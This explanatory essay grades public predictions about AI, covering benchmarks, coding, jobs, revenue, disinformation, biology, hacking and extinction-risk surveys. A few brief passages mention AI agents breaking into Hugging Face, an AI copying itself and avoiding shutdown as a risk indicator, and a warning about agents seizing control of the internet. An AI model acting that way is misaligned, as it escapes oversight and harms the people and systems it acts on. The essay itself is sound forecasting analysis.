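The correction for forcing is credible because it can lower a forecaster's score as well as raise it. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched observed temperatures very closely and would have ranked above Hansen's on that measure alone, but it failed once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing. Mitchell's model warmed too much for each unit of forcing, and he had left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so the two errors cancelled out.

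The correction left the projections' average skill score unchanged at 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change in temperature. Some of the extra passes may reflect the added uncertainty about past forcing, which makes a mismatch harder to prove. The correction also works poorly when reality is very different from the assumed path, as it was for Hansen's scenario of drastic cuts in emissions. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* shows the plain and corrected results side by side for a selection of the projections.

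The same method could work for some forecasts about AI. A researcher who expects a certain ability by 2028 could state how much computing power she assumes developers will use. If a chip shortage halves that amount, a grader can check whether AI improved as much as she expected for the computing power they actually used. A forecast about jobs could state how many employers would have to adopt AI agents, and how far entry-level hiring would then fall. Graders can measure both of these conditions, unlike "if we act well".

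### Claiming every failed warning as a success

A speaker can misuse these allowances to avoid ever being wrong. If she would claim that she was right if disaster strikes and that her warning worked if it doesn't, no outcome can count against her statement.

Tetlock's hedgehogs made excuses like this when they saw their scores. Many said they had nearly been right, and others said they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. Almost none of the experts suggested that a rival's failed prediction had also been a near miss.

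A grader should therefore first count a warning as wrong if the harm didn't happen by the stated date, and publish that score. She can add a corrected score beside it if the speaker said beforehand which action would prevent the harm, people took that action in time, and there is some sign that things went worse where they didn't. Computers left unrepaired in 2000 provide such a sign, but the months after the full release of GPT-2 provide evidence of the opposite. Hopeful speakers who blame regulators or a lack of money for a failed promise should meet the same standard. They need to have named the obstacle in advance, and results should have been better in places without it.

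Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents seizing control of the internet has a deadline of September 2027. If no AI system has that ability by then, he may credit the extra time companies spent on safeguards. That explanation would be much easier to believe if he said now how much extra time would be enough and which companies would have to spend it.

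## How accurate have public predictions about AI been?

Panels of forecasters have usually underestimated AI's abilities, while well-known enthusiasts have usually overestimated them. AI companies' revenue, however, grew faster than even most enthusiasts predicted. This record partly supports what people who review old predictions often conclude, which is that forecasters underestimate AI's abilities and expect it to change society too soon.

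### What AI would be able to do

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced one of the best sets of forecasts to grade. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats to humanity or superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to AI achievements that later happened.

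| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The least accurate forecast was for the olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. A forecaster who gave 2.3% to something that happened gets a Brier penalty of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the forecasts aren't four separate mistakes.

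Even people who feared rapid progress gave low odds to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano, records that Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance at 16%. Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. In 2025 the systems that reached gold standard all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest, so the wording of the question mattered a great deal that year. By July 2026 several systems had perfect scores.

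The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Meeting either forecast would have required companies to build expensive equipment, while an AI benchmark score can rise as soon as a developer finishes a new model.

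In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel of experts how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately, about five years early. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out in a comment, the set contained only 15 problems. The forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five.

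AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, made the opposite mistake, predicting faster progress than occurred. Their own review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. At that rate, a development expected in twelve months would take about eighteen and a half. They had predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it was 74.5%.

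The 65% is averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The writers also found a mistake in their published graph of how long a coding task AI could complete. Real progress was 66% as fast as the curve on the graph, but 104% as fast as a typical curve from their model that fits the scenario's dates.

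In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecasts. The project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which it had done badly, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up. It was also grading its own predictions, although it published its numbers and admitted several misses. The prediction in the section "China Wakes Up" that the Chinese government would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026 had not come true.

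The individual enthusiasts did much worse. jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year, judged eleven predictions about 2025. By a simple count, eight overestimated AI and one underestimated it. The underestimate was her own prediction that AI would still fail at an easy word puzzle. Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which she marked mostly false. Another person gave a 60% chance that during 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, but none did.

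Some forecasters came close to predicting AI progress correctly. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely, answered a survey about the coming year. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
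|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
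| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The predictions were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The error on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the problems models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

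### Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun

Sceptics have also made predictions with deadlines. Gary Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about whether AI will be able to do most of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten by the end of 2025, and jessicata marked him correct. A commenter thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the programming task, but one more task would not have changed the verdict.

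Marcus's financial forecast was poor. In August 2024 he wrote that the financial collapse of the generative AI bubble appeared imminent, probably before the end of that year. Instead, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025. A crash could still happen, but it would come too late to make his forecast correct.

LeCun's best-known failed prediction had no deadline. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4 could answer such questions easily when OpenAI released it in March 2023. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but he would need to specify what would.

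He was right to reject Musk's forecast for 2025. He replied "No" and argued that an AI that clever could learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. His main prediction is still open. At Davos in January 2025, he said that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use today's kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. He will have been wrong if chatbots still depend on such models in January 2030.

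Some disputes about AI predictions have no clear winner because the answer depends on the test. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, recounts one such dispute, over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports Cowen's prediction. But *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters beat the best bots on a shared set of 99 questions. Refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting would require AI to clearly outperform trained people, and neither result shows that.

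In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast is still open, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the definition precise and put the chance of such AI emerging by early 2027 at around 6%.

### Who would use AI, and how soon

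Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline was 10 September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether the forecast came true depends on that.

| Whose code? | What people reported | Grade in September 2025 |
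|---|---|---|
| The most AI-dependent start-ups | In March 2025 a partner at the investor Y Combinator said AI had written about 95% of the code at a quarter of its newest companies | True before he spoke |
| Anthropic | Amodei said in October 2025 that 90% was "absolutely true now"; others disputed it | Probably false |
| Large software companies | In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive estimated 20 to 30% and Google's gave a figure of well over 30% | Almost certainly false |

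In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products and systems in May 2026. If the share was only a little above 80% then, it is unlikely to have been 90% eight months earlier by the same measure. The second half of Amodei's forecast, that AI would write "essentially all" code by March 2026, would also be wrong at Anthropic. He was still right about the direction, because Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

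Amodei's defenders can choose a generous measure, such as counting every line a machine produces. jessicata objects that a simple script can generate enormous numbers of lines that nobody needs. She thinks code merged at big technology companies is a better measure, and by that measure she judged the forecast false. One reader replied that Amodei had been talking about jobs, so he probably meant something like 90% of economically useful code. That is the natural reading, and it makes the forecast harder to defend.

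AI writing more of the code doesn't mean that programmers work that much faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that they took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast on average. They had better tools than the people in the first trial, but they were estimating their own speed, and they work for the company that sells the tools.

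Geoffrey Hinton made an older prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016, he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015.

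Hinton made a prediction about machines and gave advice about careers. The prediction was partly right. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support had to read 44% fewer breast scans and found more cancers. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Cheaper scans can also lead doctors to order more. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. If medical schools had taken his advice, hospitals would now have a worse shortage of radiologists.

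Musk missed by more when he said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla had none at the end of 2020. When it began a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it used a small number of cars with an employee in each. Driverless taxis were possible by Musk's deadline, since Tesla's rival Waymo had opened a service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. But that service covered only one carefully mapped area and had nowhere near a million cars. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure".

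Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, has tested the gap between intellectual and practical tasks more carefully. In January 2026 she published ten predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her interim grades from August. AI had already solved the hardest olympiad problem (80%) and had arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal (20%). It wasn't clear that AI could organise a birthday party for 20 children (80%), and it was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests (20%).

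Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Two AI models helped her with the grading, and they initially disagreed about the party. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those. Planning a wedding requires dealing with caterers and relatives for months without a serious mistake, which is closer to what most employers would need from an AI worker.

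### Jobs and revenue

In May 2025, Amodei warned of harm to entry-level office jobs and higher unemployment within one to five years, so a final judgment isn't possible until May 2030. The first year has passed, and American unemployment has stayed far below 10%. That counts slightly against the warning, because someone who thought the harm equally likely in each of the five years should have expected some of it by now.

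A year later, Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an event on 5 May 2026, he cited the Jevons paradox (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased coal use because they made steam power cheaper. Similarly, if AI makes legal advice cheap, people may buy so much more of it that there is work for more lawyers.

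Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which could produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption". His two positions are compatible, since many people could lose their jobs before new demand creates others. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei had either learned something new or decided that pessimism was too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Whichever is true, his 2025 forecast should still be graded on its original numbers and deadline, even though he now emphasises something else.

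Studies of employment are also mixed. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Amodei warned about this group, but a 19% gap between groups of young workers is very different from losing half of all entry-level office jobs. The gap may also have other causes, including higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic.

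Danish evidence suggests a much smaller effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no change in either up to 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Both studies could be right, because employers may stop hiring beginners before they cut anyone's pay or hours, and the Danish data end before AI agents became widely useful.

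Hiring at the largest technology companies fits the Stanford result. People with a year or less of experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only 7% by late 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some of the panel blamed AI and others the economy, and we can't tell from the percentage alone who is right.

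The 421 forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They expected combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion, and the result was almost double. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure, so the outdated figure explains roughly two fifths of the miss. The rest came from underestimating how fast the companies would grow.

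Cotra finished third of the 421 but predicted only about $17 billion in revenue. She was slightly too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom". AI 2027 came closer, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the company reached about $20 billion.

These companies' sales grew nearly fivefold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters always expect people to adopt AI too soon. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a company can pay for AI and get little from it, but customers can stop paying when a product disappoints them.

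### Disinformation, biology and hacking

Before the 2024 elections, many experts feared that AI would flood voters with convincing lies. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press in December 2023, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He added that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

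In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. But Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said that December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that much of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI.

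Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and a count of fakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed. Still, a tsunami of fakes should have been easy to see. Kokotajlo had made a similar mistake in his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the forecast remarkably accurate, but notes that the rise he expected in AI propaganda didn't happen. His errors about technology and policy came from expecting changes too late. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022.

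Some people fear that AI could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. In early 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on harmless tasks that involve some of the same skills. Those who could use AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the core set of tasks than those who had only the internet. About four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%).

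That result is reassuring but far from conclusive. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help. Newer models may also be better at teaching.

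The 421 forecasters appear to have erred in the opposite direction. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating from medium to high in 2025, and it did. OpenAI first did so for an agent it released that July, but said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The forecasters were therefore wrong about OpenAI's rating, but not necessarily about what novices can do.

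They also gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for hacking and a 65% chance to a higher rating for models acting on their own, and both happened. The three forecasts together have a Brier score of 0.26, about what they would have scored by saying 50% each time. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could grade it.

The evidence on hacking is much clearer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. It also found that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months, which would be an eightfold increase in two years. In May 2026 the institute reported that newer models were ahead of that trend.

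These results measure ability, but an attacker also needs a target and a motive. Even so, some of the harm has already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the 421 forecasters already thought AI could lead to catastrophe, yet they underestimated its hacking scores by 20 percentage points. Brundage, however, was probably too early when he wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely that year, as jessicata found no strong sign that such AI had arrived.

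### Which way the errors ran

| Kind of claim | Usual error | Main examples | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, according to forecasting panels | Too little, too late | Olympiad gold; LiveCodeBench Pro; Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
| Capability, according to enthusiasts | Too much, too soon | Musk on AI smarter than any human; the pace of AI 2027 | Kokotajlo on Diplomacy |
| Capability, according to sceptics | Mixed | LeCun on the pushed table (wrong); Marcus on the ten tasks (right) | – |
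| Use in ordinary work | Too soon | Radiologists; robotaxis; 90% of code across the industry | Code at some start-ups |
| Revenue | Too little | The 421 forecasters; Marcus on the bubble | – |
| Jobs | Not yet known | Amodei's warning, open until May 2030 | – |
| Public concern | Too much, too soon | The 421 forecasters; AI 2027 | – |
| Election disinformation | Too much | The "tsunami" of 2024 | Some real cases, such as the New Hampshire calls |
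| Help for novices in biology | Unclear | One small trial and one company's rating | – |
| Hacking ability | Too little | Cybench | Brundage on severe incidents |

The common claim that people underestimate AI capability is true of the forecasting panels but not of the people who make headlines, and the public mostly hears from the latter. Musk predicted far more progress by 2025 than occurred, while the superforecasters of 2022 predicted far less.

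The second half holds best where many other people have to change what they do. Hospitals have to reorganise how they read scans, regulators have to approve cars, and voters have to see a fake and believe it. AI revenue grew quickly because buying AI required much less change. A programmer could subscribe in a few minutes, and a company could pay for AI long before it had reorganised any work around it. Forecasters should therefore specify whether "adoption" means buying AI, using it every day or replacing workers with it.

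AI 2027's forecast of public concern about AI may prove wrong only about timing. The AI Futures Project called this forecast the scenario's biggest miss, but thought the project might have chosen a poor measure of concern, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. The following month, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, AI's importance to American voters rose sharply.

All of these patterns could partly reflect which predictions people remember. Hinton's remark is famous because it failed, while people rarely repeat the many dull forecasts from 2016 that came true. jessicata points out that people who publish striking predictions about the next year are more likely than others to expect impressive AI, so a list of their predictions will contain many overestimates even if most experts are well calibrated. The State of AI Report grades all its own forecasts, which avoids this problem,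 but few public figures keep such a record. Panels also have a selection problem, because their organisers prefer questions with clear answers, which are easier to find for benchmarks than for changes in hospitals.

There are also far too few graded forecasts here to rank individuals. Hinton has one, Musk and LeCun have two each, and Amodei's claim about code is a single miss under most readings. The tournament had enough data to compare people, and their accuracy on questions with known answers had no clear relationship with how likely they thought human extinction was.

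## How can a claim about human extinction be assessed?

Nobody can score an estimate of the risk of human extinction in the usual way, because extinction has no precedent, it can happen only once, and no one would be alive afterward to check the forecast.

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two forecasts should then have about 52% confidence in the lower one, so survival is only weak evidence against the higher one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would require humanity to survive 32 independent periods with the same two forecasts, since 1.1³² is about 21. If the risk of extinction in each period were really 10%, humanity would have only about a 3% chance of surviving them all.

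Extinction would be much stronger evidence than survival, favouring the 10% forecast over a 1% forecast by 10 to 1, but nobody would be left to use it, so people can only ever check the forecast if humanity has survived.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A single 10% forecast of rain isn't strictly falsifiable either, since it allows for both rain and sunshine, but weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so their record can be checked. People who forecast extinction can't build such a record, so they have to say what their view implies about smaller or earlier events, and Khlaaf's criticism applies fully to anyone who won't.

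### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In the latest survey, 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, the month of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The researchers had answered 19 months before the Hugging Face incident, but the publication date means readers could easily mistake the results for a reaction to recent events.

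Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median researcher in that survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers answered a similar question. Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for that question. The mean was much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers.

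People tend to answer questions about extinction risk with round numbers like 1, 5 and 10, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few people change their minds. The change between 2023 and 2024 therefore doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the question, according to DailyAI. Even on the question with the lowest share, the median would have reached 10% if about one researcher in eight had moved up to that figure.

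Many people who quote the results also don't realise how broad the question was. The 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state, that the median view was something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But a researcher who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines would also have given a high number, and the question didn't mention continuing to build AI.

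Small changes in wording can greatly affect survey answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for the same outcome from any AI-related cause, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger effect on dates, with the median changing by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead of "high-level machine intelligence". Researchers with settled views about extinction wouldn't be so easily swayed by wording, so many probably worked out their answers on the spot.

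Critics have also questioned who answers the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects it with the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction. That is a reason to check the methods for bias, and the response rate is a better place to look than the movement. About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. Suppose 30% of the invited researchers would have put the risk at 10% or more, and that they were twice as likely to reply as the others. They would then make up 46% of the respondents. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by revealing little about the questions in the invitation. That should have helped, but nobody knows what the other 85% think.

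A different survey seems to contradict these results. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them about AI, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the answer was mostly not extinction. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which she thinks is certain. In a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. Yet the danger they most often named for the next ten years was malicious use by people, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

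The main weakness of surveying researchers is that they may all be drawing on the same few sources, and a larger sample won't fix that. In an extreme example, Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the typical answer was about 10%. He thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, including the published polls. Their answers therefore don't amount to 241 independent opinions. Researchers read the same polls, and although their answers are surely more independent than the models', it is hard to say by how much.

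### Superforecasters and AI specialists

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, spent months trying to persuade one another and could win money for doing it well. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

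| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The tournament's organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. This is surprising if the two groups disagreed only because they had different information, since months of discussion should have let them share it.

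There are plausible reasons to believe each group. Superforecasters have proved their skill on other subjects, while the specialists know more about AI and did better on the benchmark questions. But people may become AI safety specialists because they already think the danger is large, which would partly explain their high estimates.

Estimates from elsewhere vary even more, partly because people disagree and partly because the estimates are for different events. The first three examples below are personal estimates collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and The Irish Times reported the other two.

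| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | None | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Nine forecasters in 2023 | 30.5% | Death of most of humanity | 2200 | None |
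| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 | None |

The philosopher Carissa Véliz compares the last two estimates, 0.38% and 30.5%, in her book *Prophecy* and concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The estimates have different deadlines and outcomes, which explains part of the gap, but probably not all of an 80-fold difference. She is right that we can learn little about the world from such numbers. But cluelessness is not a reason for calm, because a person who truly couldn't choose between the two estimates would have to treat the risk as their average, about 15%. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she needs a separate argument for that.

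### What could both sides watch for?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes the work of 22 participants. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Again, neither side moved much towards the other.

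The more useful part of the project was a search for leading indicators, nearer events that should be more likely if the distant forecast is right. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

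To see why the effect is so small, suppose both groups agree that some alarming discovery is five times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The discovery should raise the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 56% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.6%. Both groups have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet their estimates are now much further apart in percentage points. The sceptics would need between three and four independent discoveries of that strength to reach the concerned group's original 20%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe was before any of these discoveries, and the evidence likely to arrive by 2030 isn't strong enough to overcome it.

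The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. A headline that calls one group optimists and the other pessimists would hide the fact that many of the sceptics evidently think AI is dangerous but expect the danger to arrive slowly.

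Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis without bringing people together. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of hopeful and fearful arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The disagreements were mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts or values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks progress will be gradual and that people will develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final and that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs.

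Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and for about three quarters of the conclusions, a model had to guess at premises the speakers left unstated. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, evidence could in principle reduce this disagreement. People can observe whether progress is gradual and, at least until an unrecoverable failure occurs, whether AI failures remain recoverable.

Researchers can also forecast smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. In a few years, people will be able to check the forecasts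 for the smaller disasters. The AI forecasters may just repeat what people have written about AI, as Kauk's models seem to have done, but people should be able to tell from their scores on the smaller disasters whether they do more than that.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how severe various harms might be over five years under two scenarios. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if developers and governments add no more safeguards. Hubinger also used 10%, but "catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad series of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so this claim is far less frightening than Hubinger's and much easier to check.

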